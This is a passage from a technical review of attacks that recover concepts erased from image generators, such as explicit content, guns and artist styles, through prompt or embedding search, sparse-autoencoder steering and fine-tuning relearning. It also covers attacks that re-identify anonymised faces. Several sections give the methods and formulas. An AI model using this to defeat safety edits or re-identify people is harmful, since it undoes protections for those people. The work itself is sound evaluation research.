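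Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise gives an erased model some chance of producing the concept. They assume that traces of the concept remain, and their conclusion is too weak to distinguish one model from another. Gaussian noise gives every region of the latent space a positive probability, so even a network with random weights would have some chance of producing the concept.

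**Classifier guidance** uses a small extra network, trained to recognise the concept in noisy latents. At every step it estimates the probability that the current latent contains the concept, and the program moves the latent in the direction that raises this probability:

z ← z + s · σ · ∇log p(concept | z)

The strength s is adjustable, and σ is the current noise level. The extra network contains information about what the concept looks like, so it supplies that information as well as searching for it. A separate classifier classifies the final picture, so images that fool only the extra network are less likely to count as successes. Task Vector did much worse here (30.2%) than under textual inversion (6.2%), while gradient ascent stayed at 3.7%.

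The combined results support the distinction between avoidance and destruction, with reservations. Excluding inpainting, the highest rate for any attack or probe is 75.6% for UCE, 73.3% for ESD-x, 58.2% for RECE, 35.1% for Task Vector, 21.2% for STEREO and 6.5% for gradient ascent. For ESD-u it is at least 36.9%, from completion after 10 steps. UCE and ESD-x fit avoidance well and gradient ascent fits destruction, but Task Vector and STEREO fall in between. Both would have looked considerably safer if Lu and colleagues had used only the two established attacks.

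### Probes that succeed on a model with no knowledge

Like inpainting, the probe in *TINA* (2026) may itself supply most of what it appears to find. It inverts a picture of the erased concept with an empty prompt, running generation backwards and then forwards again. *TINA* calls a successful reconstruction "definitive proof that the visual knowledge persists".

Five months later, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) undermined their own group's claim in *TINA+*. They tried the procedure on a noise predictor with random weights, which had learned nothing about any subject, and the procedure still reconstructed recognisable pictures of the target.

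For example, if a network always estimated the noise as zero, each backward step would multiply the latent by a constant below 1, and each forward step would divide it by the same constant. The "noise" at the end of the backward steps would be a faint copy of the picture, and generation would scale it back up. The network could therefore reproduce a picture of a church without containing any information about churches.

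Xiang and colleagues detect this failure by measuring the latent's energy, which is the sum of its squared values. For a clean latent z₀ with D values, the normal noising process gives an expected energy at step t of

E‖z_t‖² = ā · ‖z₀‖² + (1 − ā) · D

where ā falls from 1 to nearly 0 as noise replaces the picture. In a trained model, the backward path roughly follows this curve. With random weights the energy collapsed. TINA+ penalises paths whose energy falls far below the expected value, and in the three examples the paper shows, this spoiled the false reconstructions enough for an identity detector to reject them.

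TINA+ reconstructed churches in an average of 89.5% of attempts across eight erasure methods, compared with 49.75% for UnlearnDiffAtk. It succeeded in 78% of attempts against STEREO, while UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 10%. Xiang and colleagues conclude that current erasers often cut the link between text and image but leave the visual knowledge in place.

The narrow range of TINA+'s results is a reason for caution. Its rates for churches run only from 78% to 94% across erasers, while UnlearnDiffAtk's run from 4% to 98%. Either all eight methods leave the ability to draw churches almost untouched, or TINA+ is still mostly returning the picture it received. The control with random weights can't tell us which, because a generator that had learned everything except churches might reconstruct one nearly as well as the original model. As with Concept Inversion, the missing control is a large model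 never trained on the erased concept.

The same doubt applies to an argument by Rusanovsky and colleagues. They found many starting noises that produce each picture of an erased concept, and suggested that complete erasure may therefore be intractable.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, give the erased model a much smaller hint. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. They compare prompts such as "cat" and "dog" in the same scene to find features that respond to the concept in the original model and respond less after erasure. They then add these features' average response in the original model back into the erased model while it generates new scenes. The addition is the same for every prompt and starting noise, so it can't contain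 a copy of any particular picture.

For comparison, Shi and colleagues put the same values on randomly chosen features. With ESD-x, the real direction brought trucks back in 96% of images and the random one in 4%. With UCE, the rates were 62% and 0%. Results for ESD-u varied more. The real direction restored trucks in 79% of its images but cats in only 10%, compared with 74% for cats with ESD-x. Styles were mostly harder to restore. Van Gogh's returned in 12% of ESD-x's images, and Monet's didn't return in any images from the six methods. All these figures slightly overstate the probe's success, because they tried two ways of choosing where to add the direction and reported whichever worked better for each pair of concept and eraser.

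The random control shows that a disturbance of this size is not enough by itself to undo the edit. It does not rule out that the attack supplies the concept, because the real direction comes from the original model and random directions contain no information about trucks. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Some of their images show only the concept's texture or some of its parts, which a detector may count as a full recovery.

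### Scores built from recovery attempts

Researchers can use recovery of the erased concept as the score, instead of reporting attacks next to the usual scores. *Unlearning or Concealment?* (2024), by Sen Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues, argued that existing methods hide concepts rather than forget them, and proposed metrics that start from a recovery attack. Weng and colleagues also score erasers by how often the concept comes back. With inverted pictures and an empty prompt, it comes back more than 50% of the time for most classes, even when the tester doesn't have the erased model's weights. Faults in the attack affect a score of this kind, so these high rates are open to the same objection as TINA's.

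In *PROBE*, Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026) extend the approach to video generators. They compare three rates: the original model's, the erased model's on direct prompts, and the erased model's after a search for learned embeddings. The search minimises the usual denoising error plus an "alignment" error, which measures the difference between the clean video the model predicts and a reference video made by the original model. Xie and colleagues present the alignment error as a safeguard against recovering only the concept's usual surroundings, such as grass and a leash instead of a dog.

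If the noisy latent is a · z₀ + s · n, an error in the estimated noise becomes an error s/a times as large in the predicted clean latent, so the alignment error is the denoising error multiplied by (s/a)². The alignment error gives more weight to the noisiest steps, which may well help the search find the main object, but it isn't an independent check of what the video shows.

The table gives the average detector rates for ten objects with CogVideoX-2B. The last column is the share of the erased ability that the probe restored, calculated as (probed − erased) / (original − erased).

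| Method | Original | Erased | After the probe | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 56.2% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 32% |
| SAFREE | 56.2% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 12% |
| T2VUnlearning | 56.2% | 7.4% | 10.3% | 6% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that all three methods leave measurable capacity behind, and that methods which intervene more deeply are more robust. Two of the methods, a negative prompt and SAFREE, which adjusts attention during generation, leave the weights unchanged, so the ability to draw the objects must remain, and no experiment was needed to show this. Only T2VUnlearning edits the weights, and its average rose by just 2.9 points. Most of the percentages for single objects are multiples of 1/340, which suggests that each object was tested on 20 videos of 17 frames. Frames from one video resemble each other, and all the experiments used one random seed, so a rise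 of 2.9 points is weak evidence that any capacity remains in the weights.

The results behind the averages vary widely by object. Under the probe, T2VUnlearning's rate rose from 14.4% to 24.1% for golf balls but stayed at 0.0% for garbage trucks, which the original model drew in 78.8% of frames.

Xie and colleagues argue that because the weights stay frozen, any recovery "must originate from information already encoded in the frozen parameters". This overlooks the information that the learned embeddings take from the reference videos. The garbage truck result partly answers that objection, since five learned vectors and a set of reference videos were not enough to produce a single recognisable truck. But a weak search would give the same result.

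In video, an erased concept can also reappear in only some frames, which an overall average can hide. Xie and colleagues found this by averaging the detector's score separately at each frame. With the negative prompt and SAFREE, parachutes appeared and disappeared even before the probe, and afterwards their scores peaked at frames such as the third, ninth and eleventh. T2VUnlearning's curve stayed flat and close to zero. The highest-scoring frame matters more than the average to a developer who has promised videos without parachutes.

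## Fine-tuning that brings erased concepts back

Anyone who downloads a model with an erased concept can train it further, and many people do, usually to add a pet, a person or a style of their own. Sometimes the erased concept reappears even though the new training pictures are unrelated to it, which is known as concept resurgence. In a relearning attack, someone deliberately trains the model on the erased concept. Researchers cite both as evidence that erasure only hides a concept, but resurgence is much stronger evidence.

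### Four photographs of a dog

In November 2026, Li and colleagues tested for resurgence in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used seven methods, including their own SHACE, to erase guns, Van Gogh's style or explicit content, then fine-tuned each erased model for 200 steps on four photographs of one dog. They did this with each of three common ways of customising a generator. DreamBooth trains the model to connect a rare word with the new subject. LoRA adds small matrices to the existing weights and trains only the matrices. Custom Diffusion ties the subject to its word by changing a limited set of weights.

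The table gives the share of images in which a classifier found a gun when the prompt asked for one.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 6% | 10% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26% | 30% | 32% | 28% |
| SPM | 22% | 24% | 26% | 30% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 14% | 10% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 4% | 8% |
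| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

Nearly all the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 images per test. If so, ESD rose from 1 image to 12 after DreamBooth, which is very unlikely to be chance, and from 1 to 3 after LoRA, which could easily be. The overall pattern is more convincing than most of the individual results. Across the 42 comparisons on ordinary prompts for guns and Van Gogh's style, the rate rose in 37 and never fell, though the comparisons aren't fully independent because each "before" figure is used in three of them. The increases were smaller for Van Gogh's style, where ESD, for example, went from 2% to between 6% and 10%.

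Li and colleagues give no rate for the unerased model, so it isn't clear what share of the original ability the 24% represents.

Fine-tuning also made ESD's gun-erased model easier to attack with UnlearnDiffAtk, whose success rate rose from 20% to 51% after DreamBooth and 60% after LoRA. P4D's success rate on the same model fell from 47% to 24% after DreamBooth, but ordinary prompts then also produced guns in 24% of images, so the fall doesn't mean the model had become safer.

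Li and colleagues explain this in terms of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer that each match queries and keys separately. Customising a model barely changes some heads. After an erased model is fine-tuned, these stable heads produce outputs closer to the original model's than other heads do. SHACE therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads alone and edits elsewhere. Without this protection, the same method went from 0% to 34% after DreamBooth, compared with 6% for SHACE.

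SHACE's own control experiment casts doubt on the explanation. Protecting 30 random heads or the 30 least stable heads gave 4% after DreamBooth in both cases. SHACE did better than the two controls under UnlearnDiffAtk, at 16% against 42% and 38%, but most of that gap existed before any fine-tuning (10% against 34% and 28%). Limiting where the edit is applied evidently helps it last, but the choice of heads seems to matter little.

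Li and colleagues cite earlier work that noticed the problem, including *The Illusion of Unlearning* (2025). ResAlign (2025) simulates later fine-tuning while it erases. Its rate for guns rose by at most 4 points in the main comparison, but with two other customisation methods it rose more, from 4% to 14% with BOFT and to 12% with LoHa. Preparing for some kinds of fine-tuning therefore gives only partial protection against others.

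### Training aimed at the concept

None of these methods comes with a general guarantee against someone who trains on the erased concept itself, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tried this on ESD and UCE models in two ways. One was DreamBooth with a few pictures of the erased object. The other reversed ESD's training so that it pushed the model towards the concept:

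target = ε(z, c\*) + γ · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

Here c is the erased concept, such as a church, c\* is a broader one, such as a building, and γ sets the strength. The tests covered the ten Imagenette classes and used an image classifier.

| Erased with | Object | Original model | Erased model | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Church | 77.00% | 4.75% | 74.50% | 40.50% |
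| ESD | Garbage truck | 78.75% | 0.00% | 77.75% | 41.00% |
| ESD | Average of ten | 74.88% | 0.48% | 76.68% | 46.98% |
| UCE | Church | 77.00% | 25.00% | 76.00% | 78.50% |
| UCE | Garbage truck | 78.75% | 11.00% | 36.75% | 88.00% |
| UCE | Average of ten | 74.88% | 11.24% | 48.80% | 58.25% |

(The paper's text gives the average for reversed ESD on UCE as 59.03%, but the ten results average 48.80%.) Liu and Zhang timed the attacks for only one object, and each took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

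*LURE* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used even fewer pictures, three per concept, and restored several concepts in one round of training. After UCE had erased four Imagenette classes together, the attack raised the rate for French horns from 0% to 100% and for English springers from 0% to 92.0%. These rates include help from a verifier, a small network that rejects an image unless it recognises the target. In a test that also covered the tench, a fish, the rate for tench was 69.6% with the verifier and 36.2% without it. Rejecting bad pictures raises the score but doesn't make the model any better at drawing a tench. For springers, the verifier made little difference (92.0% against 89.6%).

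*Concept Score Relearning* (September 2026) describes an attack that works on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev. The original, unedited model first generates 40 pictures of the concept. The program adds noise to them and asks the original model for two estimates, with and without the concept's name. It then trains the erased model towards

target = ε\*(z, ∅) + η · [ε\*(z, c) − ε\*(z, ∅)]

The training target is the same as ESD's, except that a plus sign replaces the minus. The formula also works with FLUX's velocity predictions. Training takes about 2.4 minutes for Stable Diffusion and 5 minutes for FLUX on a data-centre GPU.

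The main results are for explicit content, averaged over six erasure methods. The detector flagged 7.60% of FLUX.1-dev images before the attack and 50.47% after it. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the figures were 8.60% and 40.29%. Objects and styles also came back. After ESD had erased everyday objects such as cars, cats and shoes, the attack raised their rate from 1% to 56% on Stable Diffusion and from 10% to 51% on FLUX. The rate for Picasso's style rose from 6% to 84% on Stable Diffusion and from 12% to 44% on FLUX, counting an image if the artist was among the classifier's top three guesses. Van Gogh's style returned less often, in 36% of images on Stable Diffusion and 12% on FLUX.

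An older relearning attack, ReFLUX, restored the everyday things in only 39% and 23.3% of images. Human raters saw a much smaller difference between the attacks. Twenty people compared matched images from several kinds of concept and rated from 1 to 5 how well each attack had restored the concept. The new attack averaged 4.62 and ReFLUX averaged 4.52.

After the attack, the erased FLUX models produce explicit content at a rate of 50.47%, about 2.6 times the unerased model's 19.65%, so the figure doesn't measure recovery alone. The rate is higher than the original's because the attack exaggerates the concept. With η = 1, the target is exactly the original model's prediction, and a larger η goes beyond it. In single runs against ESD, η = 1 gave 10.88% on FLUX and 17.89% on Stable Diffusion, compared with 38.25% and 32.98% at the default strength. Training the erased model to imitate the original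 therefore restored about half of the original's rate on FLUX and about a third of the original's 52.28% on Stable Diffusion, and the exaggeration produced the rest of the increase.

### When an attack scores below no attack

*Concept Score Relearning* also reports results for three prompt attacks, UnlearnDiffAtk, P4D and Ring-A-Bell. In 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and erasure method on Stable Diffusion, the attack produced explicit content less often than ordinary prompts did. With Concept Ablation, for example, the rate was 0.00% under both UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D, which on its own would suggest a very robust model, but it was 10.53% on ordinary prompts and 38.25% after relearning.

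An attacker can always type the ordinary prompt, so the best available attack can't do worse than that prompt. If an attack scores below this baseline, the search either failed or spoiled a prompt that already worked. An easy fix is to count the ordinary prompt as one of the attacks when reporting the worst case. The same problem appears in tests by Li and colleagues, where the Forget-Me-Not model, after DreamBooth, drew a gun in 30% of images from ordinary prompts and 10% under the P4D attack.

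The detector can also make an attack look weak. The 0.00% comes from a strict definition of explicit content. Under a looser definition, UnlearnDiffAtk scored 46.67% against Concept Ablation on the same images, well above the 24.21% for ordinary prompts, and 16 of the 18 pairings beat the baseline. The strict definition is probably the better measure of the concept, since the looser one flags many harmless pictures. But if the ranking of attacks changes this much with the definition, a low score depends as much on the detector as on the model.

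### Relearning or learning for the first time

A relearning attack shows the model what the concept looks like, so a successful attack may mean the model has learned the concept again from scratch. Some of the DreamBooth results clearly include new learning. After the attack, UCE's models drew garbage trucks in 88.00% of images and chain saws in 98.50%, compared with 78.75% and 77.25% for the original model. For five art styles erased with ESD, the average similarity score was 0.219 in the original model and 0.666 after DreamBooth. Caravaggio's score went from 0.226 to 0.971, which is strange for a CLIP similarity between a picture and a text, usually around 0.3. Whatever the scale, recovering old knowledge alone can't explain a score far above the original's.

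To separate the two explanations, researchers need a never-trained reference that otherwise had the same training. They would train the erased model and the reference on the same pictures in the same way, and compare the detector rates after k steps:

gap(k) = r_erased(k) − r_reference(k)

If the erased model drew churches in half its images after 40 steps and a reference model that never had the concept needed 400, most of the difference would have to come from information about churches that survived the edit. If both needed 40, the attack would show only that churches are easy to learn for a model that can already draw towers, windows and stone walls. The erasure would have worked, since nobody can expect an erased model to take longer to learn a concept than a model that never had it.

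Relearning speed has a standard measure in research on machine unlearning, the wider field that studies how to remove the effects of training data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, describe it as the number of passes through the deleted data until the model's loss falls below a chosen threshold. A longer time is supposed to mean better forgetting. They point out that times from different training procedures aren't comparable, because the learning rates and the way the loss falls both differ. A relearning time of seven minutes on one graphics card is therefore good evidence that an attack takes little compute, but we can infer little from it about what the model retained.

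Slow relearning can also be misleading. Because of its reversed guidance, an ESD model starts further from the concept than a reference model never trained on it would, so it might take longer to reach the threshold even if it has kept much of what it learned about the concept. Comparing the full r(k) curves would help reveal this, since such a model might begin improving late but then improve unusually fast.

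A stricter test asks whether anyone can tell the edited model from one retrained without the data. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, set this out as a game. A tester chooses the training data, receives the model trained on it, and selects part of the data for deletion. A challenger then produces two models, one by unlearning and one by retraining from scratch on what is left, and hands them over in random order. The unlearning method passes if no tester with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than guessing:

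P(correct guess) < ½ + a negligible amount

Brimhall and colleagues used the game to test four unlearning methods on small image classifiers. Their testers guessed correctly more than 60% of the time regardless of how much data was deleted, and every time when a whole class was deleted. One clue was that the unlearned models' outputs stayed much closer to the original model's than a retrained model's did. Some methods also overshot, making deleted pictures appear even less like training data under the unlearned model than under the retrained one.

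Passing this test when the tester can inspect the weights would fully answer the objection, because any difference in relearning speed would let the tester identify the edited model. Failing it proves much less, since failure wouldn't show that anyone can bring the concept back. ESD would almost certainly fail because it steers the model away from Van Gogh's name, which training without his paintings would not do. UCE would fail because its edit is a fixed calculation. Brimhall and colleagues prove that when training involves chance and unlearning doesn't, a tester can identify the unlearned model by repeating the unlearning on the original model and checking which of the two models matches the result.

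None of the three studies of targeted training includes a reference model that was never trained on the erased concept. This is understandable, since training one from scratch at the size of Stable Diffusion would be expensive. The closest so far is the small digit model, trained without zeros, that Pham and colleagues used for learned embeddings. A cheaper option may be to teach a generator an invented object, erase it and try to relearn it, using a copy saved before the object was added as the reference. Goel and colleagues test classifiers in a similar way. They swap the labels on some pictures from two classes, which creates a confusion that the rest of the data can't produce, and then check whether unlearning removes it. Results from an invented object might not carry over to churches or guns, because a concept added at the end of training may be easier to remove than one learned throughout.

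This objection does not apply to resurgence, because four photographs of a dog contain no information about guns. The guns that appeared after fine-tuning must therefore come from information already in the model. Some doubts remain about the classifier and the small samples.

The targeted attacks show only that restoring a concept takes little fine-tuning. Of these, the attack by Sun and colleagues comes closest to showing that knowledge of the concept survived erasure, because it uses only three pictures, which give the model little to learn from. But the erased concept was the English springer, a breed of dog, and the model had kept its knowledge of other dogs, which could have helped it relearn the breed.

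### When the attacker already has the original

*Concept Score Relearning* assumes that the attacker has both the erased model and the original, and says this covers erased versions of public models whose original weights are still available. But anyone who has the original can simply use it. Even the exaggeration on FLUX is no reason to start from the erased model, since the same training could start from the original.

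The attack is also poor evidence that an erased model still contains the concept, because the original model supplies both the pictures and the training targets. With enough training, the same procedure might add the concept to a model that never had it. The results do show that none of the six erasure methods makes a model hard to retrain.

The attack would be useful in a narrower case, where a company adds valuable abilities to a public model, erases a concept and releases the result. The public original would still draw the concept but would lack the new abilities, so an attacker who wanted both would have a reason to restore the concept in the erased model. The experiments don't include such a model.

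Reversed ESD probably depends on the original model too, although Liu and Zhang are unclear about which model provides the estimates in their target. They once describe the attack as using signals "within the erased models", but their formula uses the symbol for a model before erasure. ESD's objective suggests that the formula is right. If ESD had reached its target exactly and left the response to an empty prompt unchanged, the erased model's bracketed term would be −η times the original's, ε\*(z, c) − ε\*(z, ∅), and would point away from the concept. Adding a positive multiple of it would push the model further from churches. Real edits miss their targets somewhat, but it is hard to see how the erased model's own estimates could have raised the average from 0.48% to 76.68%. If the original model supplied the estimates, this attack has the same weakness as *Concept Score Relearning*.

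DreamBooth and the attack by Sun and colleagues need only the erased model and a few pictures of the concept, so they still matter when a developer has kept the original model private. Even then, they show that erasure does little to stop anyone who can find photographs of the concept, whether or not the erased model still encodes it.

Resurgence doesn't depend on the original either, and it can happen without an attacker. Someone who downloads the ESD model and uses DreamBooth to add a dog may end up with a generator that draws guns in 24% of images instead of 2%, without wanting guns or knowing that anyone had erased them.

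## Anonymised faces that recognition systems still identify

Hiding faces in photographs poses much the same problem as erasing concepts from image generators. Both involve removing one thing and keeping the rest, and a picture can look anonymous while software still identifies the person. Some researchers working on face anonymisation were attacking altered pictures by training recognition systems on them twenty years before anyone attacked an erased model.

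*Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) counts a face as de-identified only if the person is unrecognisable to both software and human observers, and other features, such as the expression, stay usable. Re-identification means linking the altered data back to the person. Many papers on faces use "anonymisation" to mean de-identification.

Blacking out the whole face prevents recognition, according to *k same net* (2019), but it also removes everything else that someone might want to study. The dispute is about methods that leave more of the picture intact.

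### Masking both sides of the comparison

A face recognition system enrols people by turning each labelled photograph of them into a list of numbers. For a new picture, it computes the same kind of list and returns the enrolled person with the closest list.

The obvious way to test a mask is to enrol clear photographs in a recognition system, submit masked ones and see how far accuracy falls. Newton, Sweeney and Malin (2003) called this naive recognition in *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images*. They also tested parrot recognition, in which the attacker masks the enrolled photographs too. Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023) report in *A False Sense of Privacy* that Newton's team found parrot recognition much more effective.

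Naive recognition compares a masked new photograph, T(x), with an unmasked enrolled photograph of the same person, y, so much of the difference it measures is damage from the mask T. Parrot recognition applies the same mask to the enrolled photograph and compares T(x) with T(y). Both photographs then carry the damage, so it largely cancels out and leaves whatever differences between people survived the mask.

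Anonymised faces often retain a lot of information. Pixelating a face to a 16 by 16 grid leaves 256 coloured squares, or 6,144 bits at 24 bits per square. Picking one person out of 300 takes only log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. Most of the 6,144 bits describe things like lighting and pose, but the rest can easily include the 8 or so bits about the face needed to identify someone.

Hanisch and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that cuts every face into blocks and always shuffles them in the same order. A recogniser trained on clear faces would probably fail to identify the shuffled faces, so the method would get an excellent score on the usual test. But anyone who worked out the order could restore every pixel. The shuffle is like the imaginary edit that only blocks the name "Van Gogh".

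### What averaging guarantees

In the journal version of their report, Newton, Sweeney and Malin (2005) proposed k-Same, a method that doesn't depend on how the attacker trains. It takes k similar faces from a collection, averages them, and replaces each one with the average. One version averages the pixels. The other, k-Same-Eigen, describes each face as a mixture of standard patterns and averages the mixtures.

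A recogniser can give only one name for the averaged picture, and k people share that picture, so the name is right for at most one of them:

accuracy ≤ 1/k

With k = 10, k-Same prevents any recogniser from identifying more than 10% of the collection. In *Face de-identification*, Sweeney describes the aim as producing faces that software can't reliably recognise "no matter how good face recognition software may become". The claim in ESD's abstract that nobody can circumvent the edit is about as ambitious, but k-Same's guarantee has a short proof.

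Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022) point out in *Fantômas* that the proof holds only if each person appears once and nobody adds pictures or people later. Photographs on social media rarely meet these conditions. If two photographs of the same woman end up in different groups of ten, and she is the only person in both groups, anyone who knows who is in each group can identify her with certainty.

### Three faults in the usual tests

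Neural networks later let attackers do more than mask the enrolled photographs. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) attacked three ways of altering images, including pixelation and blurring. According to Todt and colleagues, McPherson's team trained the recognition model itself on images altered by each method.

Few others had done anything similar. Hanisch and colleagues surveyed 49 papers on anonymising biometric data, most of them about voices, faces or ways of walking. Only 8 trained a recogniser on anonymised data, and 12 used more than one recogniser. One considered whether an attacker could reverse the anonymisation, and only in theory. They blame the habit of borrowing tests from research on recognition, which they say causes three faults:

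- The attacker doesn't know about the anonymisation and so can't adapt to it.
- Researchers assume that the recogniser that works best on clear pictures also works best on altered ones.
- The tests use large collections with many similar people. This makes the task hard for a recogniser, and therefore easy for an anonymisation method.

To examine the first two faults, they applied ten anonymisation methods to photographs of 1,000 celebrities, so a random guess would be right 0.1% of the time. They tried several standard recognisers and a version of one of them, ArcFace, that they had retrained on anonymised photographs of 9,000 other people.

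In the main comparison, every recogniser enrolled anonymised photographs, so even the standard ones were using parrot recognition. They still identified fewer than 30% of faces for every method except Fawkes, which makes tiny changes meant to mislead recognition software. The retrained ArcFace stayed below 30% for only three of the ten methods. It identified more than 60% of faces anonymised with blurring, Fawkes or DP Snow, which turns random pixels grey. Evidently, the attack needed both anonymised enrolment photographs and a recogniser that had learned which features of a face survive a blur.

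The test on gait, a person's way of walking, shows that testing anonymisation against an attacker that has not adapted to it can be misleading. A recogniser trained on clear recordings of 57 people did no better than chance on any of six alterations, including one that deleted everything except the legs. Once the recognisers had trained on altered recordings, the legs-only version was among the easiest to identify people from.

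Adapting didn't always help. CIAGAN replaces each face with a synthetic one, and against it the recogniser trained on clear faces did best. With DP Snow, a training set with 75% anonymised pictures worked better than one with 100%. A tester looking for the worst case therefore has to try several attackers, and can't assume that the best-informed one is the strongest. (Hanisch and colleagues set each method's strength so that accuracy would start low, so their results don't show which method protects people best.)

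For the third fault, they reduced the number of people from 1,000 to as few as 3. Accuracy rose for every method, but so did the chance level, which is 33% with three people. They also tried selecting people instead of drawing them at random, for instance by keeping those whom a recogniser identified most reliably after anonymisation. For k-Same with averaged pixels, selecting the three people this way raised accuracy from about 60% to 90%. To allow for chance, the score can be rescaled so that 0 means guessing among N people and 1 means no mistakes:

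(accuracy − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

On this scale, the rise is from 0.40 to 0.85.

Those figures don't contradict the 1/k limit. The collection had several photographs of each person, so Hanisch and colleagues averaged each photograph with faces from a separate set of 200 people. The people in the test therefore didn't share one picture, as the proof requires.

The high score is partly a result of the selection. Some of the 3 most recognisable people out of 1,000 could have ranked that high by chance, because each person had only about two to five test photographs. Repeating the split into training and test pictures ten times reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The 90% figure is far too high as an estimate of the average person's risk. It is more reasonable as a warning about the most exposed people in a collection, whom anonymisation is also supposed to protect.

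### Restoring the face before recognising it

Todt and colleagues divide the attack into two steps. A network first tries to restore the clear face, and an ordinary recogniser then identifies the result. They assume the attacker knows that the pictures have been altered but not how. The attacker can still run other photographs through the same process, as any user could on a social media site that blurs faces automatically. This produces pairs of clear and altered pictures for training.

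The researchers trained the network on pairs of images from 4,500 celebrities and tested it on altered pictures of 300 others. The recognition systems compared each restored face with other, clear photographs of those 300 people. Random guessing would identify the right person 0.33% of the time.

The network can undo an alteration in two ways. Reconstruction fills in missing parts using what faces have in common, for example by giving a hidden eye the colour of the visible one. Inversion reverses the alteration itself and can be exact. To allow for both, the network has convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring pixels, and one linear layer, which can connect any part of the picture to any other.

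Of 15 anonymisation methods, 11 turned out to be at least partly reversible.

| Kind of alteration | Number of methods | Identification after restoring |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling blocks or pixels | 2 | Almost as good as with clear photographs |
| Blur, pixelation, noise, eye masks and similar | 9 | From slightly better (DP Samp) to nearly complete recovery (DP Snow) |
| Averaging with other faces | 2 | 15% at most |
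| Replacing the face with a synthetic one | 2 | 15% at most |

Across all 15 methods, three recognisers identified 49.2% of the restored faces on average. The rate never exceeded 15% for the last four methods, so it must have averaged at least 61% for the other eleven.

The last four methods aren't necessarily anonymous, because 15% would still be 45 times the chance level. Parrot recognition worked better than restoring the face for three of them and for eye masks. Todt and colleagues suggest that a wrongly reconstructed feature can reduce recognition accuracy more than a missing one. Testing only for reversal would underestimate the risk from these methods.

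Whether the shuffled blocks seemed secure depended on the attacker's tools. Earlier researchers had reversed some anonymisation methods with Pix2Pix, a general network for turning one kind of image into another. It failed on the shuffled blocks, and so did Todt and colleagues' own network when they removed its linear layer. A tester who had only Pix2Pix would have passed a method that an attacker can undo exactly. Similarly, AdvUnlearn's erased models looked safe until RECORD searched for prompts more effectively.

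DP Snow's mathematical guarantee does not protect a person's identity. The method replaced half the pixels with grey and satisfies a form of differential privacy, which limits how well an observer can tell two neighbouring inputs apart. In the proof, two pictures are neighbours if they differ in a single pixel, so the guarantee protects each pixel's colour, but the remaining half of the pixels still show whose face it is. Todt and colleagues acknowledge that adapting such methods to colour pictures may also have weakened them. The proof for the erasure method SCORE has a comparable gap because it covers only one collection of prompts.

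Software was not much better than people at matching anonymised faces to clear ones. Todt and colleagues asked 98 people whether an anonymised picture and a clear one showed the same person, and gave recognisers the same pairs with the anonymised face restored. The recognisers usually did better, but for most anonymisation methods the gap was within 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is rough because each method had only eight pairs. It only weakly supports McPherson and colleagues' idea that human observers are no longer the right standard.

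### When a laboratory attack overstates the risk

All the recognisers in these studies ran on the researchers' own computers, where an attack may work better than elsewhere. *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (Wenger, Falzon and colleagues, 2022) examines a related threat, in which someone steals the lists of numbers that a recognition system stores and turns them back into faces. The best method put the right person among the top matches at least 80% of the time on the researchers' own recognisers. It did so less than 5% of the time on two commercial services, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Rekognition, with 5,000 people enrolled and up to five matches per picture.

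The method behind the 80% adjusts a picture until a recogniser's numbers for it match the stolen ones. One of the two local recognisers had produced those stolen numbers, so its high score partly reflects that the pictures were fitted to its own output. An attack on an erased model can get an inflated score in the same way if the same detector is used to optimise the attack and to judge the pictures.

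The commercial result still isn't reassuring. Wenger and colleagues report that both the commercial systems and human participants re-identified reconstructed faces at at least four times the rate expected by chance. But re-identification rates of 5% and 80% would justify very different decisions about how urgently to protect the stored numbers.

### What researchers measured in 2026

Wei and colleagues reviewed 112 methods of face de-identification and counted 69 different metrics used to evaluate them. The three most common are attack success rate (about 36% of methods), SSIM, which scores the structural similarity of two images (about 30%), and FID (about 25%). Evaluations of about 15% of the methods include ratings or recognition tests with people.

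Here the "attack" is the altered face, which succeeds when it fools the recogniser. A high attack success rate is therefore good for privacy, which is nearly the opposite of what it means for erased models.

All the methods in the survey report some measure of privacy, usually by testing against a recogniser. In this respect, papers on faces are ahead of many erasure papers. However, the survey sorts the tests by metric and not by what the recogniser was trained on, so we can't tell from the 36% how many methods faced an attacker that adapts. A method can have a high fooling rate against a recogniser that has never seen an altered face. Wei and colleagues' formal definition is stricter because it requires protection against any recogniser, while a fooling rate covers only those tested. They also note that methods based on small, misleading changes transfer poorly to unfamiliar recognisers.

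In *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism*, Celona, Bianco and Schettini (2026) describe the drop in recognition accuracy as the main measure of privacy. Another common measure is the distance between a recogniser's numbers for the original and altered faces, with a larger distance counting as better protection. The shuffled blocks would probably do very well on both measures. Celona and colleagues also mention reversal tests, citing Todt and colleagues.

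### How closely erasure matches

| | Face anonymisation | Concept erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Test without adaptation | Recogniser trained on clear photographs | Detector rate on ordinary prompts |
| Test with adaptation | Recogniser trained on altered photographs, or restoring the face first | Search for prompts, embeddings or weights that work on the erased model |
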